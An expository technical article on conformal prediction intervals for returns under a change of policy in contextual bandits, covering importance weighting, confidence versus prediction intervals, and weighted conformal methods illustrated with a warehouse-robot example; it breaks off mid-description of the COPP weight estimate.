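# Conformal prediction intervals for returns under a change of policy

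## What does it mean to predict the return of a policy that has never been run?

A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives each available action a probability in every situation. A warehouse robot, a doctor or a recommendation system can each follow one. Off-policy prediction forecasts the outcomes of one policy from records that a different policy produced. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use a model's past errors to construct a range for the next outcome and give a probability that the range will contain it. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, and Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, combined the two subjects at about the same time. Both groups wanted a range for the outcome of a single future case under an untried policy, without assuming any particular shape for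 the distribution of outcomes.

### Episodes, policies and logs

An episode is one complete run of a policy, from a starting state to the end. It may involve a single decision, such as a doctor's choice of treatment for a patient, or hundreds. The return is the total reward collected in the episode. If the total measures an expense or a harm instead, smaller returns are better. Even under a fixed policy the return is random, since the policy may choose its actions at random and the same action can turn out well or badly. The context is whatever the decision-maker can see before acting, such as the patient's age and medical history. Problems with a context and one decision per episode are called contextual bandits, and most of the theory starts from them.

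The logging policy, which many papers call the behavior policy, is the policy that produced the recorded data. The target policy is the new policy whose outcomes someone wants to predict. Each record in the log holds a context, the action that followed and the return.

Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, list the usual obstacles to running the target policy to find out what it does: ethical objections, limited resources, and the risk of trying an unproven policy on real patients, customers or roads. Taufiq (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of a doctor with a new treatment. A randomized trial could test it, but trials are expensive and slow, and some are unethical. Records of past patients already exist, but they help only if some of those patients received the new treatment.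 This condition is called overlap and is discussed below.

Evaluation from logs can therefore be used to decide whether to deploy a policy, which is the role *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it. It also has weaker data requirements than searching for a good policy, because the log only has to cover the situations and actions that the given policy leads to. Finding the best policy requires a log that covers what the best policy would do, which nobody knows in advance.

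### A robot with two ways of working

Suppose a robot does one task per episode, working in either a "careful" or a "quick" way. Careful work costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. Quick work costs 1 with probability 0.5, 4 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3. The task is the same every time, so there is no context to record. The robot works quickly in 20% of episodes under the logging policy and in 60% under the target policy.

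The distribution of cost under each policy is a mixture of the two columns for careful and quick work. Under the logging policy, a cost of 1 has probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, a cost of 4 has probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, and a cost of 10, which only quick work can produce, has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Under the target policy, the shares of careful and quick work are 0.4 and 0.6, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.16 and 0.18.

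| Cost | Careful | Quick | Logging policy (20% quick) | Target policy (60% quick) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The robot's engineer does not have this table but has a log of past episodes and knows how often each policy works quickly. The engineer must infer from these how bad an episode under the target policy may be.

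An importance weight expresses the change of policy as a number, the probability of a data point under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. The weight is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a quick action and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a careful one, so each quick episode in the log counts as three episodes and each careful episode as half of one. The weights exist only where there is overlap, meaning that the logging policy has some chance of taking any action the target policy may take. If the robot had never worked quickly, the log would contain no cost of 10, and no calculation could recover one from it.

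### Split conformal prediction

If the policy did not change, the engineer could use conformal prediction to predict the cost of the next episode under the old policy. The method dates from the late 1990s, and *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2005, second edition 2022) is the standard reference. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, fits its model only once. The error rate one is willing to accept is α, so α = 0.1 corresponds to an interval with 90% coverage.

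1. Divide the logged episodes into two parts. Fit a predictive model on one part and hold the other back. The episodes held back, n in number, are the calibration data.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly a return y fits the model's prediction for context x. Compute the score of every calibration episode.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number. Call this score q.
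4. For a new episode with context x, return the set of all values y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

The engineer worries only about high costs, so the robot's cost can itself serve as the score, and the interval contains every cost up to a bound. Suppose 99 calibration episodes fall in roughly the expected proportions, with 81 at cost 1, 12 at cost 4 and 6 at cost 10. The rank k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. In increasing order, the 82nd to 93rd costs are all 4, so the 90% upper bound is 4.

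The rounding and the n + 1 in the third step matter most in small samples. With ten calibration episodes, the plain 90% quantile is the ninth smallest score, and a new score (ties aside) falls at or below it with probability 9/11, about 82%. The adjusted rank is 10, which raises the probability to 10/11, about 91%. With fewer than nine calibration episodes, k is larger than n, and the only interval with guaranteed 90% coverage is the whole real line.

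Holding back the calibration data means that the model and the threshold q are each based on fewer episodes. It is necessary because a flexible model can fit its own training data almost perfectly, and its errors there are much smaller than its errors on new episodes. For a similar reason, the engineer can't use the calibration data to choose the better of two models. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise on why the guarantee no longer holds after such a choice.

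### Why the interval covers

The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes this as every ordering of the observed values being equally likely. Exchangeability is somewhat weaker than the usual assumption that data are independent and identically distributed. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a finite set, which are not independent.

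The proof is a matter of counting ranks. Suppose that no two scores are equal, and place the score of the new episode among the n calibration scores. Under exchangeability the new score is as likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, so its rank takes each value from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1). The interval contains the new return exactly when the new score is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. If it is, fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, and its rank among all n + 1 scores is k or lower. If it is above q, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and its rank is higher than k. Coverage therefore has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, and rounding up adds less than one,

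1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the new return) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The argument does not depend on the shape of the cost distribution or the quality of the model. A poor model produces large scores and a wide interval, but the coverage does not change. The probability is an average over calibration sets and contexts, so the coverage is marginal and is not guaranteed for any particular context.

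When scores can tie, the lower bound on coverage still holds, but the upper bound can fail. Angelopoulos and colleagues correct the upper bound by adding the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. The robot has only three possible costs, so that probability is close to 1 and the corrected bound is uninformative. With logs of 99 episodes, the method returns a cost bound of 4 about 92% of the time, 10 about 7% and 1 about 1%, which gives an average coverage of 94.3% under the logging policy. A continuous score would have given exactly 90%. The coarse costs therefore make the method somewhat too cautious, which is the better way to err in a safety setting.

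### The choice of score

Any score yields valid coverage. Shafer and Vovk distinguish this validity from efficiency, which is how narrow, and so how informative, the interval is. Efficiency depends on the score and the data. The most common score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction of the mean return. It produces an interval of the form f(x) ± q, which is equally wide for every context. When some contexts are far more predictable than others, the predictable ones get wider intervals than they need.

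Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from a pair of estimated quantiles instead. For 90% coverage one fits a model of the 5% quantile of the return, l(x), and a model of the 95% quantile, u(x). The range from l(x) to u(x) already varies in width with the context, but its coverage is only as good as the two fitted models. The score measures how far a return falls outside this range:

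s(x, y) = max{ l(x) − y, y − u(x) }.

The score is positive when the return falls outside the range from l(x) to u(x) and negative when it falls inside. The conformal interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q, so calibration widens the range if the quantile models made it too narrow and shrinks it if they made it too wide.

The robot's 99 calibration episodes can illustrate how the scores work, but they have no contexts, so they can't show the advantage of letting the width vary with context. Under the logging policy, the mean cost is 1.9, and the 5% and 95% quantiles are 1 and 10. For simplicity, we assume the fitted models estimate these values exactly.

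| Cost | Episodes | Score: cost itself | Score: absolute error | Score: quantile-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 2.1 | −3 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 90th smallest score | | 4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Resulting interval | | up to 4 | −0.2 to 4 | 1 to 10 |

The interval based on absolute error includes negative costs, which cannot occur. The quantile-based interval contains every possible cost, so it is useless as a warning. It is two-sided, allowing 5% of episodes to fall below it and 5% above. No episodes have unusually low costs, so the lower 5% goes unused, and 6% of episodes cost 10, which is more than the upper 5% allows, so the interval has to include 10. Fitting only an upper quantile, at 90%, gives the bound of 4 again. The choice of score should depend on the question, and questions about safety are usually one-sided.

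With real contexts, the quantile-based score tends to do much better. In 2019, Romano and colleagues compared methods on eleven standard regression datasets, with 20 random splits of each and a target of 90% coverage. Neural networks with the absolute-error score gave intervals with an average length of 2.16, in units of the mean size of the response. The quantile-based score reduced this to 1.40, and coverage was within a tenth of a percentage point of 90% in both cases. Quantile networks without the calibration step covered only 88.5%. On two datasets of Facebook comment counts, the random-forest version covered more than 90% because of equal scores, as in the robot example. Wan and colleagues use the quantile-based score in their 2025 off-policy method. They prove that if the quantile estimates converge to the true quantiles under the target policy, the interval converges to the one built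 from those true quantiles.

### What a change of policy breaks

Suppose the robot now switches to the target policy, and the engineer keeps the bound of 4 computed from the log. Under the target policy, a cost of at most 4 has probability 0.66 + 0.16 = 0.82, so an interval with a nominal coverage of 90% contains the cost of only 82% of episodes. Averaged over all possible logs of 99 episodes, including those that yield a bound of 1 or 10, the coverage is 83.2%. More data of the same kind would not help, because as the log grows, the bound converges to 4 and the coverage to 82%.

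The proof fails at the step about ranks. For one logged episode and one new episode under the target policy, the probability that the logged episode has cost 1 and the new one has cost 10 is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. The probability that the logged episode has cost 10 and the new one has cost 1 is 0.06 × 0.66 = 0.040. Exchangeability requires these probabilities to be equal. Because the new episode has the higher cost too often, its score tends to rank too high among the others, and k/(n + 1) is no longer the probability of coverage.

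Coverage can also be too high. If the target policy worked quickly in only 10% of episodes, a cost of 10 would have probability 0.03 and the bound of 4 would cover 97% of episodes. An interval taken straight from the logs is therefore too short when the new policy is riskier than the old one, which is when a reliable interval matters most.

Taufiq and colleagues locate the change precisely. Write P(x) for the distribution of contexts, π(a | x) for the probability that a policy takes action a in context x, and P(y | x, a) for the distribution of the return given both. The joint distribution of context and return is then

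P(x, y) = P(x) · Σₐ π(a | x) P(y | x, a).

A new policy replaces π, but the same patients arrive and a given treatment has the same effect on a given patient. The distribution of the return given the context changes because it is a sum over actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each one. For the robot, quick work leads to a cost of 10 with probability 0.3 under either policy, but the share of quick work rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

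Statisticians had already extended conformal prediction to covariate shift, in which the distribution of contexts changes but the distribution of the return given the context does not. A change of policy instead changes the distribution of the return given the context and leaves the distribution of contexts the same. Importance weights can correct for this because the only part of the formula that changed is the policy, and the engineer knows the target policy and can look up or estimate the logging policy.

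### The standing assumptions

Any such correction requires that the parts of the formula assumed to be unchanged do stay the same, and that the log contains information about them. Three assumptions ensure both conditions, and they apply to nearly every method in the field.

Overlap has a stricter and a looser form. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) requires the logging policy to take every action, in every context, with at least a fixed positive probability. Wan and colleagues require only that the importance weights have a finite upper limit, which is 3 for the robot. This is easier to satisfy, because the log may lack actions that the target policy never takes. Overlap can also hold but be weak. If the robot had worked quickly in 1% of logged episodes, the weight of a quick episode would be 60, and a log of 1,000 episodes would contain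 about ten of them, perhaps three with a cost of 10. The engineer would have to base any conclusion about accidents under the target policy on those three episodes.

There must also be no hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. Taufiq gives the example of a patient's existing illness that influenced both the doctor's choice of treatment and the recovery but is missing from the record. In a variant of the robot example, suppose the floor is wet half the time, and quick work leads to an accident and a loss of 10 with probability 0.5 on a wet floor and 0.1 on a dry one, which averages to the earlier 0.3. Suppose also that an operator allowed quick work only on dry floors and never recorded the state of the floor. Accidents then occur in 10% of the logged quick episodes. A target policy that works quickly 60% of the time regardless of the floor would have an accident in 18% of its episodes,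 but an estimate from the log would be 6%, however long the log and however well its episodes are weighted. Nothing in the log reveals the error. The assumption is safe when the actions were drawn at random with recorded probabilities, as in a randomized study or the original robot example. When people chose the actions, the assumption is a judgment about how they worked.

Finally, the environment must keep the same distribution of contexts and the same distribution of returns for each action in each context. Zhang and colleagues also require that the recorded action would have produced the recorded return under any policy. This can fail when episodes affect one another. If quick work wears out a shared gripper, a quick episode is riskier under a policy that is quick 60% of the time than it was in the old log, and the 0.3 in the table no longer holds. Most proofs also assume that the logged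 episodes are independent of one another and that the logging policy stayed the same throughout.

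## How does an interval for one episode differ from a confidence interval for expected cost?

When these assumptions hold, the log contains information about two different quantities: the cost of the robot's next episode under the target policy, and the average cost over all such episodes. Write Y for the cost of one future episode. Y is random, and stays random however long the log is. Its expected value E[Y] is a fixed number that the engineer doesn't know. Under the target policy,

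E[Y] = 0.66 × 1 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.18 × 10 = 3.10,

although no single episode can cost 3.10.

### Two targets and two guarantees

Let C be an interval that the engineer computes from the log. C is a confidence interval for the expected cost, with confidence 1 − δ, if

P(E[Y] lies in C) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only C is random in this statement, because a different log would have produced a different interval. C is a prediction interval with coverage 1 − α if

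P(Y lies in C) ≥ 1 − α,

where both the log and the new episode are random. The two error rates therefore measure different risks. A confidence interval fails when an unlucky log misleads the engineer about a fixed number. A prediction interval can fail in the next episode even if the engineer knows the distribution of costs perfectly.

The two kinds of interval also respond differently to more data. Suppose the engineer could log n episodes under the target policy. The cost has a standard deviation of 3.4, so a 95% confidence interval for the expected cost is roughly 3.10 ± 6.7/√n, which is ±0.67 after 100 episodes and ±0.07 after 10,000. This interval shrinks toward a point as n grows, while a prediction interval settles on the spread of the costs. Its 90% upper bound settles at 10, because 18% of episodes cost that much. A confidence interval from 3.03 to 3.17 estimates the expected cost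 precisely, but it contains none of the robot's three possible costs, so it would never contain the cost of the next episode.

Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction because the outcomes in their data from a short-video platform were heavy-tailed, and a mean describes such outcomes poorly.

Even for a single starting state x, the value function V(x) = E[Y | X = x] is the mean cost over all the episodes that could follow. A patient goes through only one of those episodes, and its cost can differ from the mean.

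### A limit on the mean and a limit on each episode

Suppose the robot's owner sets a cost limit of 5. The target policy meets the limit if it applies to the mean cost, which is 3.10, but if it applies to each episode, the policy exceeds it in the 18% of episodes that cost 10.

Over 1,000 independent episodes, the total cost will be about 3,100, and with 95% probability between roughly 2,890 and 3,310, so an accountant with a budget of 5,000 has no reason to worry. But about 180 of those episodes will go over the limit. If a cost of 10 means that the robot has injured someone, this matters to whoever is responsible for safety, because lower costs in the other 820 episodes do not make up for the injuries.

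Conversely, the expected cost can violate the limit even when almost every episode respects it. Under a different policy, for example, the robot destroys itself with probability 0.01, at a cost of 500, and otherwise an episode costs 1. Then 99% of episodes respect the limit of 5, and a 95% upper prediction bound computed from a long log is 1. But the mean is 0.99 + 5 = 5.99, which violates the limit, and a budget of 5,000 for 1,000 episodes would run out about two times in three. The prediction bound does not reflect this because it puts no limit on how bad the excluded episodes can be.

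A bound on expected cost is appropriate for a budget over many episodes, because low costs in some episodes can offset high costs in others. When a single episode can cause harm that nothing later can offset, the appropriate bound is a prediction bound for that episode.

A constraint on expected cost and a constraint on the cost of individual episodes each imply only a little about the other. When costs cannot be negative, the share of episodes costing t or more is at most E[Y]/t, by Markov's inequality. A mean of 3.10 therefore guarantees only that at most 62% of episodes cost 5 or more. Conversely, if a share p of episodes costs more than 5 and no episode can cost more than B, the mean is at most 5(1 − p) + Bp. Without a known maximum B, coverage gives no upper bound on the mean.

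### One-sided bounds

A safety limit on cost needs only an upper bound U, with P(Y ≤ U) ≥ 1 − α. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) builds a two-sided interval by intersecting a lower and an upper bound, each with error rate α/2. (A Markov decision process has several decisions per episode, and each action can affect the next state.) An engineer who cares only about high costs can drop the lower bound and use the full error rate α for the upper one.

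Whether the robot's policy meets a cost limit of 5 depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. With a long log, the one-sided 80% bound is 4, since 82% of episodes cost 4 or less, so the policy passes. The upper end of a two-sided 80% interval is the 90% quantile, which is 10, so the policy fails. It also fails under a one-sided 90% bound, so whoever sets the limit also has to set α.

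### The usual interval for the mean

The standard confidence interval for a policy's expected return uses the importance weights from the previous section. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) multiply each logged return by its episode's weight. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the expected return under the target policy. For the robot, a careful episode has a weighted cost of 0.5 or 2, and a quick episode has a weighted cost of 3, 12 or 30. The expected weighted cost under the logging policy is 3.10, which equals the expected cost under the target policy.

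A concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, then supplies the margin. Hoeffding's inequality, for variables between 0 and b, gives the upper bound

E[Y] ≤ (average weighted cost) + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here b is 30. The table assumes that the average comes out at exactly 3.10, and compares this bound with one that treats the average as normally distributed.

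| Logged episodes | 90% upper bound on the mean, Hoeffding | 90% upper bound on the mean, normal approximation | 90% quantile of one episode's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.32 | 4.02 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.12 | 3.39 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.42 | 3.19 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 3.20 | 3.13 | 10 |

The engineer needs about 290 episodes to show with Hoeffding's inequality that the mean is below 5, but no number of episodes will bring the last column below 5.

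Long episodes make b, the largest possible weighted return, very large because the weights of successive actions multiply. In 2015 Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that must climb out of a valley, with at most 20 decisions per episode and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, although the largest observed in 100,000 episodes was 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million on the expected return, which is uninformative because the expected return cannot be negative. Thomas and colleagues' method caps the weighted returns at a threshold chosen on a separate 5% of the data. Capping cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean. This method gave a lower bound of 0.154, compared with a sample average of 0.191.

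This trick works in the wrong direction for costs, because capping the largest weighted costs would understate the danger. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) obtains upper bounds by negating the variables, applying the lower bound and negating the result. The robot's engineer could also work with the saving 10 − Y, which is never negative. Subtracting a lower bound on the expected saving from 10 gives an upper bound on the expected cost.

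Strict bounds of this kind still need a lot of data. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports that a tight lower bound can take up to 10 million episodes in some problems. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead. They can also use the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the log. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), the bootstrap can need roughly a tenth as much data, but its stated confidence is only approximate.

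### Bands for the whole distribution

The share of episodes that exceed a limit is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 when an episode exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, so the methods for means apply to it. With 10,000 logged episodes and an estimate of exactly 18%, Hoeffding's inequality places the robot's share of episodes above 5 between 14% and 22%, with 95% confidence. This interval may be enough for an engineer who has one fixed limit.

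Two groups extended this idea in 2021 from one limit to all limits at once. Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, estimate the target policy's distribution function F(t) = P(Y ≤ t) by

F̂(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{yᵢ ≤ t},

where wᵢ is the weight of episode i and the last factor is 1 if its outcome is at most t and 0 otherwise. The weights can push this sum above 1, in which case they set it to 1. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

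4 w_max ln(4/δ)/n + 2 √(2 w₂ ln(4/δ)/n)

of the truth at every t simultaneously. Here w_max is the largest possible weight and w₂ the mean squared weight under the logging policy, which are 3 and 2 for the robot. With 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.089. The share of episodes above 5 then lies between 9% and 27%, which is a wider range than before because the statement holds for every limit.

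*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) constructs a band from separate confidence intervals at a few chosen values of t, dividing δ among them. Because a distribution function never decreases, these intervals also bound it between the chosen values. The band gives bounds on the mean, the quantiles and the conditional value at risk, which for costs is the average over a chosen share of the worst episodes (9.4 for the robot's worst 20%). All these bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, so the engineer can use the same calculation to check both a budget and a limit on single episodes.

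The smallest t at which a band's lower edge reaches 1 − α is a prediction bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over logs, this bound covers at least a fraction 1 − α of future episodes. Its coverage averaged over logs is therefore at least (1 − δ)(1 − α), which is slightly more than 90% when α and δ are both 5%. Split conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only for coverage averaged over logs.

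This bound does not depend on the starting state. That makes no difference for the robot, which always starts in the same state. A hospital, however, would get the same bound for all its patients, which would be too high for stable patients and possibly too low for frail ones.

Quantiles are also hard to estimate from a band, because a small error in F̂ can change them a lot. Huang and colleagues prove that such an error causes only a proportionally small error in the mean, the variance or the conditional value at risk. The robot's 81% quantile is 4 and its 83% quantile is 10, so an error of two percentage points in F̂ can more than double the bound. The band still gives a valid interval for a quantile, but Huang and colleagues leave open how fast that interval narrows with more data.

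### Where the literature blurs the two

The distinction is easy to miss in papers that apply conformal methods to policy evaluation, which traditionally estimates a mean. Foffano and colleagues define the value function V(x) as an expected total reward and then state that Y stands for it. Yet each of their calibration points pairs a starting state with the total reward of one logged episode, and their coverage theorem concerns a new pair of the same kind under the target policy. They therefore prove coverage of the random return, and in their experiments they call the result a prediction interval for the cumulative return. A reader who took it for an interval around V(x) would overestimate the uncertainty about the policy's average and wrongly expect more data to remove it. It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and take a confidence interval for the range of outcomes one patient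 may face.

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) supplements the logged episodes with synthetic ones from a generative model trained to imitate them. One of its two methods, DR-PPI, estimates the expected return over all starting states. It averages the synthetic returns under the target policy and corrects the result by the average gap between weighted real returns and synthetic ones. The resulting interval is an ordinary confidence interval, not a conformal one. It relies on a normal approximation, and a theorem in the paper shows that it covers the expected return in the limit of large samples.

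CP-Gen, the conformal method, is for a single starting state s:

1. Fit the generative model on half of the log.
2. For each episode in the other half, generate synthetic episodes from the same starting state under the logging policy, and record the real return minus each synthetic return.
3. Reweight these differences to represent the target policy, and take their central 1 − α range as a band.
4. Add the band to the model's average return from s under the target policy.

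Mandyam and colleagues present the result as a confidence interval for V(s), but their theorem guarantees only that the band contains the difference between one real and one synthetic return with probability at least 1 − α, minus a loss due to estimated weights. This does not guarantee coverage of V(s), though they argue that it is enough because V(s) is itself an expectation. In the robot example, with a perfect generative model and an unlimited log, the 90% band for the difference in cost under the target policy runs from −9 to 9, and the final interval from −5.9 to 12.1. The interval contains the mean but never shrinks towards it. It can also miss the mean. If the policy that costs 1 or 500 is both the logging and the target policy, and a poor model generates only episodes that cost 1, the difference is 0 in 99% of cases. With a long log, the band then collapses to 0 and the interval to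 the single point 1, far from the expected cost of 5.99, even though the theorem holds.

In their experiments, Mandyam and colleagues checked whether the intervals contained V(s), with a target of 95%. CP-Gen's intervals did so in 98% of runs on an inventory problem, 94% on hospital records of potassium treatment, and 92% on both a sepsis simulator and a simulated running robot. These are good results, but the theorem does not guarantee similar coverage of V(s) in other settings. The average width was 5,577 on the inventory problem, where the true value was −413, but only 65 on the running robot, whose simulator is deterministic and where the true value was 1,990. One would expect this difference if the width reflects the spread of single returns.

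CP-Gen would need only a small change to give a guarantee for one episode. Its last step would add the band to the return of one fresh synthetic episode instead of to the average of many. The theorem would then apply directly to the real return, but the centre of the interval would vary from one synthetic episode to the next.

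## How does reweighting logged outcomes correct the interval?

A conformal interval computed directly from the log fails under the target policy because the new episode's score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. Importance weights give the correct, unequal probabilities, which the engineer then uses to choose the threshold almost as before.

### Exchangeability with weights

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replaced exchangeability with a looser condition. Write z for a data point, meaning a context together with a return. The points z₁, …, zₙ₊₁ are weighted exchangeable if their joint density has the form

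f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) · … · wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) · g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where g does not depend on the order of its arguments. Any asymmetry between the points then comes from the weight functions w₁, …, wₙ₊₁. If they all equal 1, the condition is ordinary exchangeability.

Logged episodes and one new episode satisfy this condition whenever they are independent and there is overlap. Let p_b be the density of a data point under the logging policy and p* its density under the target policy. The joint density of n logged points and one new point is p_b(z₁) · … · p_b(zₙ) · p*(zₙ₊₁). With w = p*/p_b, this equals

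w(zₙ₊₁) · p_b(z₁) · … · p_b(zₙ₊₁).

The product of the p_b terms does not depend on the order of the points, so it can serve as g. The weight function is 1 for each logged point and w for the new point.

### Why the weighted interval covers

Suppose someone shows the engineer all n + 1 data points in shuffled order and asks which one is new. Every ordering that puts zᵢ last has density w(zᵢ) · g, and there are n! such orderings. Dividing by the total over all orderings cancels both n! and g, which leaves

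P(the new point is zᵢ, given the unordered set) = w(zᵢ) / (w(z₁) + … + w(zₙ₊₁)) = pᵢ.

The chance that a point is the new one is therefore its normalized weight. We can check this on the robot with one logged and one new episode. As computed earlier, the logged episode costs 1 and the new one 10 with probability 0.148, and the reverse happens with probability 0.040. If the two costs are 1 and 10, the new episode is the one that costs 10 with probability 0.148/0.187 = 0.79. A cost of 1 has weight 0.66/0.82 = 0.805 and a cost of 10 has weight 0.18/0.06 = 3, so the normalized weight of the 10 is 3/(3 + 0.805), which is also 0.79.

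Given the unordered set, the new episode's score thus equals the i-th score with probability pᵢ. By the definition of a quantile, the score falls at or below the 1 − α quantile of this distribution with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for every unordered set, so it also holds on average over them.

The quantile still depends on the new episode's own score, which the engineer does not know yet. Tibshirani and colleagues solve this by moving that episode's share of the weight to infinity, which does not change whether the interval covers the episode's return. If the score lies above the quantile, moving its weight further up leaves the quantile unchanged. If the score lies at or below the quantile, moving its weight up can only raise the quantile, so the score still lies at or below it.

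The resulting threshold is the smallest score q for which

The cutoff q must be large enough that the logged points with scores at most q carry at least a fraction 1 − α of the combined weight of all logged points and the new point.

When all weights are 1, the threshold is the k-th smallest score from ordinary split conformal prediction, with the same n + 1. Only relative weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the threshold unchanged. If the weights of all the logged points add up to less than the required total, no finite q satisfies the inequality and the threshold is infinite. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) includes this case explicitly in its algorithm.

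The argument gives no general upper limit on coverage. Without weights, each point has only 1/(n + 1) of the total probability, so the quantile cannot overshoot the 1 − α level by much. A heavily weighted point can have most of the probability, which allows a much larger overshoot. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that if the weights are bounded and no scores are tied, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most a constant divided by n.

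### A first test, and the price in data

Tibshirani and colleagues developed the method for covariate shift, in which only the distribution of contexts changes. In 2019 they tested it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using five properties of the section and its airflow as the context. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and drew a shifted test set from the rest. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of unshifted test points but only 82.2% of shifted ones. Using the true weights raised coverage of the shifted points to 90.8%, and using weights estimated by logistic regression or random forests raised it to 91.0%.

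Coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without them. A common rule of thumb explains this by an effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals n when all weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only n_eff calibration points, coverage varied about as much as it had for the weighted method.

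Weighted conformal prediction has become the standard tool for covariate shift, according to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026). The paper studies the coverage of an interval computed from one fixed calibration set. It proves that a better algorithm could not remove all of the loss from uneven weights, because part of it comes from the shift itself.

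### Weights for outcomes instead of actions

A change of policy is not a covariate shift, but Taufiq and colleagues observed that the proof above holds whichever part of the density changed. It needs only the ratio of the two densities at a data point. The distribution of contexts is the same in both and cancels, so the ratio is

w(x, y) = Σₐ π*(a | x) P(y | x, a) / Σₐ π_b(a | x) P(y | x, a),

where π* is the target policy and π_b the logging policy. For continuous actions, such as doses of a drug, integrals replace the sums.

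This weight applies to an outcome, whereas the weights of 3 and 0.5 in the robot example applied to actions. Action weights are easier to compute because they require only the two policies. But the target policy has not yet chosen an action for the new episode, so the episode's action weight could be either 3 or 0.5, and action weights cannot be used directly in the conformal threshold.

The two kinds of weight are closely related, since w(x, y) is the average action weight among logged episodes with context x and return y. Take 100 logged episodes in exactly the expected proportions:

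| Cost | Careful episodes (weight 0.5) | Quick episodes (weight 3) | Sum of action weights | Outcome weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 10 | 66 | 66/82 = 0.805 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 16/12 = 1.333 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 18/6 = 3 |

Averaging makes the weights more even, which raises the effective sample size of these 100 episodes from 50 with action weights to 78 with outcome weights. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Cornish and Doucet, 2023) uses the same idea to estimate a policy's mean return, and proves that the resulting estimator has lower variance than standard estimators based on action weights. For the robot's mean cost, the variance of one weighted cost falls only from 51.6 to 48.3, because most of it comes from costs of 10, which have a weight of 3 under both schemes.

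### The algorithm

The new episode's weight depends on its return, which is the quantity to be predicted. Taufiq and colleagues therefore test each possible return separately. Their method, conformal off-policy prediction or COPP, works as follows:

1. Split the log into training episodes and calibration episodes.
2. On the training episodes, fit a model for the score, a model P̂(y | x, a) of the outcome distribution and, unless the logging policy is known, a model of that policy.
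3. Compute the score and the estimated weight of every calibration episode.
4. For a new context x, take a grid of candidate returns. For each candidate y, estimate w(x, y), give the new point that weight and compute the threshold.
5. Keep y if its score s(x, y) is at most its own threshold.

To estimate a weight, they draw h actions from the target policy and h from the estimated logging policy, and compare how probable the outcome model makes y under each group:

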